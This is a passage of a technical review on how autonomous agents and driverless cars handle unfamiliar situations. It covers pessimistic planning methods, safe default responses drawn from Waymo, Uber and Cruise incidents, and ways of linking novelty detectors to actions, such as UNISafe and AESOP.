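| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route | −13 | −3 | 7 | **−3** | −13 |
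| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | **−6** |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible weights drives through the lava, just as if it were sure that lava had a value of 0, while a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample many possible weights and have the robot plan for the worst of them. In their tests, choosing the worst case separately for each square was much more reliable than choosing it once for the whole route.

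One problem with planning for the worst is that the robot's choice depends on where designers set the zero point for reward. If they give one action zero reward, the robot will choose it unless another action scores higher under every sampled set of weights. If the zero point is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. In these tests, using average behaviour in training as the zero point worked best, probably because the test worlds were still mostly like the training world.

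The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test world was 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered a lava square. In the simple version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it received 50 noisy numbers for each square and had no indicator for lava. The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took Alice's reward literally. This was also true in the harder version if the reward was based directly on the 50 numbers.

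All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was likely to label some lava squares "target". Limiting it to those three labels removed the information that would have made the robot unsure.

The method requires the robot to know what its training world contained and to solve many planning problems. It also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes something close to what the designer wants. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, there might be no simple weighting of those values that expressed "avoid lava".

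### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend this kind of caution to uncertainty about how the world works. Their agent has a set of world-models that each predict the observations and rewards that will follow the agent's actions. It updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, then selects models from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across the selected models.

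In the lane example, each possible object can stand for a world-model. With β at 0.95, the car considers the bag and the block, whose probabilities add up to 0.995. It passes slowly because the largest loss across those two is 2. It considers the child only if β is at least 0.995, and then it brakes. Unlike CVaR, this rule gives no weight to models outside the set.

The agent also has a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, and sometimes lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

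Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent gives the true world-model at the start, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. As β approaches 1, so does this limit.

The proof uses a hypothetical world-model that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. The two models make the same predictions until then, so no observation before E can make the hypothetical model less credible relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the hypothetical model stays in the set that the agent considers. Causing E has no value under that model, so the agent does something else, or defers to the mentor if every action looks worthless.

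Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this method does not require the designers to describe E, or even think of it. However, the required degree of pessimism can be extreme. The product c × w is the starting probability of the imagined model. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the chance of causing E below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999.

The theorem cannot protect against every new event at once, either. The proof works for an event only if its imagined model has a probability above 1 − β. With β at 0.99, that threshold is 0.01, so fewer than 100 models can exceed it. Every moment is new in some respect, so the agent's starting beliefs determine which new events it will avoid.

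The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that a program could recognise E within certain time and memory limits. It allows the mentor to cause E. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that may take. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal, since nobody could compute its choices unless the set of models were very simple.

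*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a more practical version of pessimism to language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate several and keep the one that a separate reward model scores highest, but this can select a strange answer that the reward model overrates. The paper's method trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed network on familiar text. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar, and the method treats such answers pessimistically. The paper reports that this reduces the selection of overrated answers with little added computation, and proves an improvement in a simplified linear setting.

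The prediction error is a kind of novelty score, so the method can also reject a good answer for being unusual. This matters little when there are other good answers to choose from, but a car has to deal with whatever object is in its lane, even an unfamiliar one.

### Learning risk from experience

After an agent has met an object a few times, it can begin to estimate the risk from what happened, as with the shiny black patches of road in Liu and colleagues' example.

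Suppose a car has crossed 200 shiny black patches at normal speed without slipping. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance of slipping on the next one: (slips + 1) / (crossings + 2), which is 1/202, or about 0.5%. If slowing down prevents a slip, and the penalty is 3 for slowing down and 400 for slipping, the car should slow down when the chance of slipping exceeds 3/400, or 0.75%. The estimate is below that, so the car continues at normal speed. If it then slips on the next patch, the estimate rises to 2/203, or about 1%, and the car should slow down for every shiny black patch.

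Liu and colleagues point out that the car may give too much weight to one bad experience. In this example, another 64 safe crossings at normal speed would bring the estimate back below 0.75%. But the car now slows down for every patch, so it never makes those crossings and its estimate may never improve.

A better description of the patches can solve this. Suppose 180 of the crossings were in mild weather, with no slips, and 21 were in freezing weather, including the one with the slip. The estimates are then 1/182, or 0.55%, in mild weather and 2/23, or 8.7%, in freezing weather, so the car should slow down only in freezing weather.

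For a surface the car has never encountered, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, which comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption. The car can sometimes get evidence without taking the risk itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that if the car in front drives over an unfamiliar object without trouble, the car behind might do the same. This is weaker evidence if the vehicle in front is a lorry with more ground clearance.

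An agent can also apply what it has learned about danger in one setting to another. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations. The networks tend to agree where they had many training examples and to disagree elsewhere. The agent repeatedly samples N networks and improves its behaviour against the predictions of the k most pessimistic. With k = 1 and N = 20, this is roughly equivalent to optimising CVaR over the worst 5%.

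In one test, the agent drove on a simulated two-lane road with a ditch on each side. During training, it was rewarded for driving fast on the road and penalised for hitting obstacles, which appeared only in the ditches. The researchers then put obstacles on the road. Agents that used the networks' average prediction almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, although the researchers had not specified that slowing down was cautious. They did so because some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road.

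This kind of caution requires enough experience of what is safe. In another test, the agent received a reward of 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0 for a mistake, but it could always choose an eleventh action for a reward of 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed it images of clothing. When they added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the training images, greater pessimism no longer made the agent choose the eleventh action more often. The networks had not seen enough examples to learn that this action always earned a reward.

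### Whether caution makes an agent useless

The main objection to this approach is that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will hardly do anything. Most situations are unfamiliar in some way, and some unfamiliar things are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Tests by Cui and colleagues showed that current models also tend to be too cautious.

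This is a sound objection to the pure worst-case rule. Harsanyi (1975), criticising the rule's use in political philosophy, argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that it leads to absurd decisions. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The rule can even fail to recommend any action, because once the car's risk assessment includes the possibility that something unlisted might make any action disastrous, all its actions have the same worst case.

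The objection is weaker against rules that limit how much of the tail they consider, because these can be cautious in some situations and not in others. In the clothing test, the 1-of-20 agent chose the safe eleventh action for 89% of the images when it planned for each one separately, compared with about 2% for an agent that trusted one network. On familiar digits, the 1-of-20 agent chose the safe action only 2% of the time, and all the agents tested named between 96% and 99% of the digits correctly. When the 1-of-20 agent had to find a single policy for all the clothing images at once, it chose the safe action for only 29% of them.

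Caution can also make an agent more useful, if the alternative is frequent failure. *DiffCVaR* (2026) trains a robot to adjust its level of caution as it moves among obstacles. The researchers tested it with more obstacles, and then with larger ones, than it had met in training:

| | Reached the goal | Collided | Average trip time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More obstacles: adaptive caution | 88.2% | 7.8% | 16.25 |
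| More obstacles: three other methods | 40.4–48.2% | 51.8–59.6% | 5.85–6.76 |
| Larger obstacles: adaptive caution | 95.2% | 3.2% | 14.47 |
| Larger obstacles: three other methods | 47.2–58.2% | 41.8–52.8% | 6.03–6.87 |

The cautious robot took more than twice as long but reached its goal about twice as often. Using CVaR was not enough by itself, because one of the methods that collided in more than half of the runs also used it. The test covers only part of the problem, because the obstacles were more numerous or larger than before but not of an unknown kind.

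How cautious an agent should be depends largely on whether it can recover from a mistake. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. In the Minecraft-like world, a bad guess wastes a few steps and an unfamiliar trader may be giving away pogo sticks, so an agent that avoided everything new would lose more than it gained. On the road, unfamiliar objects seldom benefit a car, and the drawbacks of caution are mostly delay and the danger of stopping in traffic.

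Planning for the worst does not always mean avoiding the gold, either. If the robot in Lavaland knew that an unfamiliar square was worth either 0 or +10, the worst result for the direct route would be −3, and the robot would take it. A rule that avoids variation in reward could still reject the route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes inverse reward design this way, as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the possible reward functions. The robot that plans for the worst misses the gold only when it cannot rule out lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the main way to settle such cases.

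## Is slowing down or stopping a safe default?

An agent that cannot describe an object well enough to judge its risk needs a default response, chosen beforehand by its designers. In Liu and colleagues' framework, the greeting robot's default is to do nothing, and a self-driving car's is to slow down or stop.

The robot can safely do nothing because the hotel lobby works without it, and at worst a guest goes without a greeting. A moving car has no equally safe option. If its software does nothing new, the car continues at its present speed. Braking affects everyone behind it, and once the car has stopped, it may be an obstacle itself. In the earlier examples, braking hard always had the same invented loss of 10. Incidents on real roads, most of them in 2026 and involving driverless taxis from Alphabet's company Waymo, show how much that loss can vary.

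### The minimal risk condition

The engineering body SAE International publishes J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. The 2021 edition defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 3 system on SAE's scale can rely on a human driver to take over, but systems at levels 4 and 5, which include driverless taxis, have to reach this condition by themselves.

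J3016 leaves open how and where the car stops. Depending on what has gone wrong and on the road, the car may stop in its own lane, move out of traffic first, or return to its depot. J3016 defines terms and does not set safety requirements, so it puts no limit on the risk that remains. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night can meet the definition and still be in serious danger.

J3016 describes the minimal risk manoeuvre mainly as a response to a system failure, or to the car leaving the conditions it was designed for, such as a mapped city in good weather. Reacting to an object in the road is part of ordinary driving. An unfamiliar object on a mapped street in good weather is neither a failure nor a departure from those conditions, so it may not trigger the manoeuvre, even if the manoeuvre is well tested.

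### Slowing down without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow for such water but not stop. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April.

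Novelty detection would not have helped, because water is familiar and the car had already detected it. The car had also correctly identified that it might not get through, but it lacked an estimate of the water's depth and a response suited to that depth.

Slowing down makes most collisions less harmful, because the energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. But a car that enters deep water slowly is still in danger. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars.

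Slowing down gives the car more time to decide whether to stop. At 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. At 20 mph it needs less than 6. Both distances are longer on a wet road, but the slower car still needs far less room. The extra time is useful only if the car decides before it reaches the water.

The water's depth is hard to see because the surface hides the road, but a car with a detailed map could estimate it. If the map shows that the road is 12.4 metres above sea level at the water's edge and 11.9 metres at the bottom of the dip, the water is at most about half a metre deep, unless the flood has washed the road away. Without a map that gives these heights, the car would have good reason to stop before reaching the water.

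Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drove, using weather controls and map changes, to make them less likely to meet a flooded fast road. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) listed the final remedy as still under development. Restricting routes works for floods the company can predict.

In an earlier accident, on the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber did not slow down in time and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it could do so only near a crossing.

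Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It also predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. She was walking steadily across the road, but the car repeatedly failed to predict that she would enter its lane. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but held back its response for a second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms.

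At the first detection, the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was about 110 metres from the point of impact. Firm braking would have stopped it in about 28 metres, so a car that slowed for any unidentified object near its path would have had plenty of room. It would also have slowed for many harmless objects, which is the problem Uber's delay was meant to solve. The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

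### Stopping in the wrong place

Stopping may put a car in more danger. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes a Waymo stranded on a level crossing on 17 November 2026. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, the car reversed off the tracks through a gate arm, damaging the arm. There were no reports of a train hitting the car.

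Reversing through the gate was probably the right response once the car had stopped on the tracks, whatever made it stop there. If a collision with a train has a loss of 1,000 and a broken gate a loss of 5, the car should break the gate once the probability of a collision if it stays exceeds 0.5%. A strict rule against hitting barriers would have kept it on the tracks. Waiting to enter the crossing until there was room to leave it would have been better still. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials mentioned the incident when they called for more local control over driverless cars.

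On an ordinary road, the danger of stopping depends on speed and on the traffic behind. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v, and the one in front brakes hard. If the driver behind takes t seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide unless the gap between them is at least

gap = v × t

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between the cars has to be at least 15 metres in town, at 10 metres per second, and 45 metres on a motorway, at 30 metres per second. With a 20-metre gap, a hard stop is therefore safe in town but causes a collision on the motorway. The car in front could brake more gently, at 3 metres per second squared, to give the driver behind enough time to react. But it would need 150 metres to stop from motorway speed instead of 64, so it would have to detect the object much sooner.

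The number of cars that stop together also matters. According to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026), several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm on 18 November, the day after the San Diego incident. They caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there. Stopping short of deep water may be safest for a car and its passengers, but several cars that stop on the same streets can block the way for everyone else.

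Heavy traffic and blackouts can cause this problem as well as floods. On 4 July, heavy traffic after a firework display left dozens of Waymos stranded in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes. In December 2025, Waymo had to take cars off the road when a blackout put out the city's traffic lights.

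Simultaneous stops are much worse than scattered ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops once a day and needs five minutes of help from one staff member. If the stops are spread evenly over the day, three or four cars are waiting at any moment. If a storm stops all 1,000 at once and 20 staff are on duty, the last car waits more than four hours. A designer who tests one car at a time will not discover this delay.

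The harm also depends on who needs the road. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but have disrupted emergency crews' work. A five-minute delay behind a stationary taxi is a nuisance for most drivers but can be fatal for a patient who needs an ambulance.

### Staying stopped

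A default response also needs a rule for when it ends. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned junctions where police officers direct traffic by hand, because a car might stop for an officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, states that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

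Waymo had encountered a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must generally wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that some of its cars stopped for a bus and then moved off while the lights were still flashing. It had also designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, which could conflict with the need to wait. Waymo updated the software, but NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

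If an officer stops a car and then disappears behind a lorry, the car should stay stopped until it has positive evidence of a new instruction, such as a wave, because losing sight of the officer is not permission to go. However, if the officer has gone home, the car could wait indefinitely, so it also needs to recognise signs that normal traffic control has resumed, or have some way to get help.

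Moving to a better stopping place can be much worse than staying still. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

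Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. According to its filing with NHTSA, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull out of traffic when it should have remained stationary. Pulling over and staying put both fit SAE's definition of reaching a minimal risk condition. Leaving the lane is often safer after a minor side impact because it reduces the chance of a second collision. But the software chose between these defaults based on its mistaken classification of the crash. Blocking a lane is far less risky than moving unless the car can rule out that a person is underneath it.

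### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

Waymo also issued two recalls in 2026, in June and November, because its cars drove into closed parts of freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the June recall followed six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

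Waymo said that in the Bay Area events its system may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car avoiding one danger enters a place that may be more dangerous. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said his car went through the cones "and then sped up straight away", in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

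The June remedy updated the software to slow the car by default when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. This rule is sensible because the car does not have to be certain. The update also recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority. Every driverless-capable Waymo had it by 29 June.

Cars nevertheless entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Slowing by default inside a construction zone does not keep a car out of it, and the car cannot start slowing until it notices some sign of the zone.

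The year's four recalls are easy to confuse:

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring, 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but might not stop | Limits on routes and weather; final remedy still under development in May |
| June, 26E035 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software by 29 June |
| November, 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered and stayed in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a final remedy |
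| November, hand signals | 4,488 | Might not stay stopped for an officer | New software by 6 November |

The June figure counts cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways, while the November figure covers both the fifth and sixth generations. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, but that is the June count. NHTSA's notice on the hand-signal recall gives 4,488, as the Chinese news outlet 界面 reported in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), and Rivers gives the same number for both November recalls.

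California's regulator banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November, partly because one of its cars tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Police create these by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past, but police blocked it. The company then took its cars off freeways nationwide.

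In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first rolling roadblock. He did not know what the police car was doing, but he slowed down and stayed behind it, which worked. This is good evidence for slowing as a default. But Hogan realised that something unusual was happening. Software that registers only a slow vehicle ahead will not apply a default for unfamiliar situations, and could overtake as it ordinarily would.

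### Choosing a default to fit the setting

The road incidents show that an action's regret depends on the setting as well as the object, so the earlier condition for an alarm to be enough becomes

L(a, o, s) − min L(a′, o, s) ≤ ε for every possible object o

where s is the setting, including the place, the speed of the car and the traffic around it. Designers do not need one action that meets this condition in every setting. They can choose a different default for each, because a car often knows its setting much better than it knows the object. A map shows where the level crossings are, for example, and sensors can measure the gap to the car behind.

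| Setting | A reasonable default for an unknown object |
| --- | --- |
| Slow street, with room behind | Stop in the lane |
| Motorway, with a car close behind | Brake gently, and leave the lane if the side is clear |
| Level crossing | Wait before the tracks, or clear them before stopping |
| Immediately after a collision | Stay still |
| Road under water of unknown depth | Stop before the water |

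These defaults can conflict. After a collision on a level crossing, a car that stays still may be hit by a train, and one that moves may drag someone. Either action could turn out much worse than the other, so the car has to weigh the probabilities and find out whether a person is underneath it or a train is coming.

Even a suitable default may be unavailable by the time the car needs it. A car travelling at 18 metres per second that first detects the water from 10 metres away cannot stop in time, so even before anything goes wrong, its planner has to make sure the car can still stop safely.

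A single car also cannot choose well if the danger comes from the whole fleet, because it may be unable to detect that nine others have just stopped on the next street. The operator has that information and can send the remaining cars another way or suspend the service, as Waymo did during the November storm. As a default, suspending a taxi service does fairly little harm, although passengers already on the road still need to get somewhere safe.

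### Comparison with human drivers

Most of these incidents involve Waymo, which reported in September 2026 that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers quotes. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but small errors in the comparison are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The figure covers all driving, most of which is routine, so it is weak evidence of how the cars respond to unusual things. In an invented example, human drivers have 98 serious crashes in ordinary conditions and 2 in unusual ones, while driverless cars have 1 and 4 over the same distance. The driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but twice as many in unusual conditions. Real driverless cars may do better than people in both.

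Counts of serious crashes also leave out most of the harm a bad default can do. The closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, and blocking an ambulance or stopping on a railway line does not count as a crash unless something hits the taxi. A fair test of a default would compare driverless cars with human drivers in the same unusual situations, and count delays and near misses as well as crashes.

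## How can a detector's output be connected to the choice of action?

A default response is useful only if something triggers it in time and the agent can still carry it out. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that engineers should deal with unfamiliar data at the level of the whole robot. Most research on such data measures how much accuracy a single model loses, but in a robot that model is one component among several, and the same kind of error may or may not matter. A delivery drone will probably be fine if its vision system misses an unfamiliar breed of bird far away, but it may crash if the system misses a nearby tree.

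A robot also has to do something at every moment, even when its monitor has just raised an alarm. Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers have to design the monitor, the planner and the fallbacks together.

Hodge and colleagues review detection from the viewpoint of safety assurance, and likewise expect engineers to plan the response to an alarm before deployment. The plan should cover the immediate action, how to assess the alarm's impact, and how to fix the cause. The right action may depend on the cause. A car that has left the conditions it was designed for might have to end its trip, while one that meets something its model learned poorly may be able to carry on with another sensor.

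There are four main ways to connect a detector to an action, and real systems often combine them:

| Design | What it assumes | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch to a fallback at an alarm | The fallback is safe and within reach whenever an alarm may sound | The alarm comes too late, or the fallback adds a hazard |
| Feed uncertainty into the planner | Uncertainty is high where the model is wrong | The robot avoids harmless things, or acts on a confident mistake |
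| Call a slower reasoner | The robot can stay safe until the answer arrives | The answer is late or wrong |
| Correct the observation or the action | Some familiar behaviour suits the new case | The robot repeats a behaviour that does not fit |

### Switching to a fallback

In the simplest design, the agent uses its ordinary controller while the novelty score is below the threshold and switches to a fallback, such as landing or stopping, when the score reaches it. This works when the same fallback is acceptable for everything that could trigger it.

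The fallback has to be safe wherever the agent is. Sinha and colleagues warn that a drone that lands when its vision becomes unreliable might come down on a busy road. A fallback may therefore need a different source of information from the one that failed. For example, if fog has made the camera images unfamiliar, a fallback that uses the same camera to find a landing site still relies on those images.

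The threshold is all that turns the score into an action, so engineers need a sound way to choose it. Conformal prediction is a common one. The engineers set aside n familiar observations that they did not use in training, compute their novelty scores and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 observations and an α of 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

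If a new familiar observation comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. This holds for any detector, however poor, as long as the observations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

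But the guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every observation a random score would still have a 5% false alarm rate, but it would catch only 5% of novelties. To limit missed novelties in the same way, engineers would need held-out examples of them, which they can't have for objects that nobody anticipated.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a robot that checks its surroundings ten times a second, because it means a false alarm every two seconds on average. A delivery drone that landed at each one would complete very few deliveries.

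### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

A planner can also consider how uncertain each action's result is. It might apply a penalty for uncertainty when scoring each action, much as *RiSE-Drive* does for results that vary between plausible futures, or rule out every action a whose uncertainty, u(a), exceeds a limit ε. Unlike a novelty score for an object, u(a) can differ between actions in the same scene. For example, a robot's model may predict very well what happens if the arm keeps still but poorly what happens if it pulls a block sideways.

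*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such a limit in UNISafe, a safety filter, which checks the actions another controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. UNISafe checks each action using a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of the robot to predict what will happen next.

A world model can be badly wrong about things missing from its recordings. In one simulation, a car had to stay out of an area that it had never entered during training. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter.

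UNISafe therefore trains several networks to make the same prediction and uses their disagreement, which tends to be greatest far from the training data, as u. The measure leaves out the randomness that the networks expect in any case, so an action with a naturally variable result does not count as unfamiliar. Each predicted state z then gets a safety margin:

m(z) = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ℓ(z) is positive for states the model has learned are safe and negative for known failures, and κ is a scaling constant. A negative margin counts as a failure, so UNISafe treats a state as a failure if it is a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds ε.

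Checking only the next state would not be enough, because a tower of blocks may still be standing when nothing can stop it from falling. UNISafe therefore learns a value for each state, which is the worst margin the robot would meet from then on if it always took the safest action. Leaving out a discount factor, the value is

V(z) = min { m(z), max V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the available actions. If the proposed action leads to a state whose value is above a small threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it takes the safest action it has. The same calculation thus supplies both the warning and the fallback, and the robot can turn back before it reaches an unfamiliar state.

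Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
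| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, although about a third of the runs it kept from failing ended in a time-out. The version in the last row failed slightly less often but timed out much more often. It would be the better choice only if a time-out were less than a tenth as bad as a failure.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the limit ε. In the car simulation, the filter with the calibrated limit correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the limit by 0.3, accuracy on unsafe states fell to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

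They also used UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes blocks from a tower without toppling it. A person controlled the arm, and UNISafe intervened when the person moved it erratically. The researchers then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the falls than the filter for known failures.

UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no new disturbance or visual distraction appears while it works. It can keep a robot from moving into unfamiliar situations, but its assumptions exclude an unknown object suddenly appearing in a car's lane. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adds that UNISafe can be too cautious, because it keeps a robot out of unfamiliar areas even when they are harmless.

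### Calling a slower reasoner

A large language model can often work out what an unfamiliar object means for a robot, but it may need several seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system built to deal with this delay. A fast detector determines when to consult the language model, and a planner keeps the robot safe while it waits for the answer. The paper's main example is a drone delivering a package.

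Before the drone flies, engineers record descriptions of ordinary scenes. A small language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. In flight, an object detector describes what the camera shows, such as a bicycle tyre on the ground, and the small model converts that description too. In its simplest version, AESOP scores the scene by its closest match in the records:

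s(e) = −max (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

where e is the new embedding and the maximum is over the recorded embeddings eᵢ. The score is −1 for a perfect match and rises as the match gets worse. To set the threshold, the engineers score each recorded scene against all the others and take, for example, the 95th percentile.

When the detector raises an alarm, AESOP sends the description and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field, to a larger language model. The model reasons in writing about the hazard, then either lets the drone continue or picks a fallback. In one real flight, a keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone was already on the landing spot, the model chose a different spot.

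Even before an alarm, the planner calculates the normal route and a route to each available fallback site at every time step. It makes all these routes begin with the same action, and keeps the fallback routes identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest the language model should take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch while it waits for the answer, usually slowing down to keep the sites within reach.

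Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach, within a fixed time, whichever site the language model picks. The proof assumes that the planner predicts the drone's movements correctly, that the model's answer arrives within K steps, and that at least one fallback is reachable at the start. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the chosen site. A planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the delay in the model's answer succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning a recovery only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

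These results show that the drone could carry out the language model's choice, but they don't show whether the choice was good. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the anomalies that needed one and 10% of those that did not. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 82% and 28%. But GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer and GPT-3.5 took 3.1, so the team used GPT-3.5 on the real drone. The simulation had allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer.

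Both models are now several generations old, and a current one would probably judge better. The fast detector has a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed. On simulated driving scenes with correct descriptions, a detector built on a very small language model caught 69% of anomalies and one built on a larger model caught 95%, both with a 5% false alarm rate. The larger model took about 0.3 seconds to process a scene, more than ten times as long as the small one.

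AESOP has no rule for what to do when an answer comes too late. Sinha and colleagues leave this to future work, but the agent could use a default action chosen for the setting.

### Reasoning before the alarm

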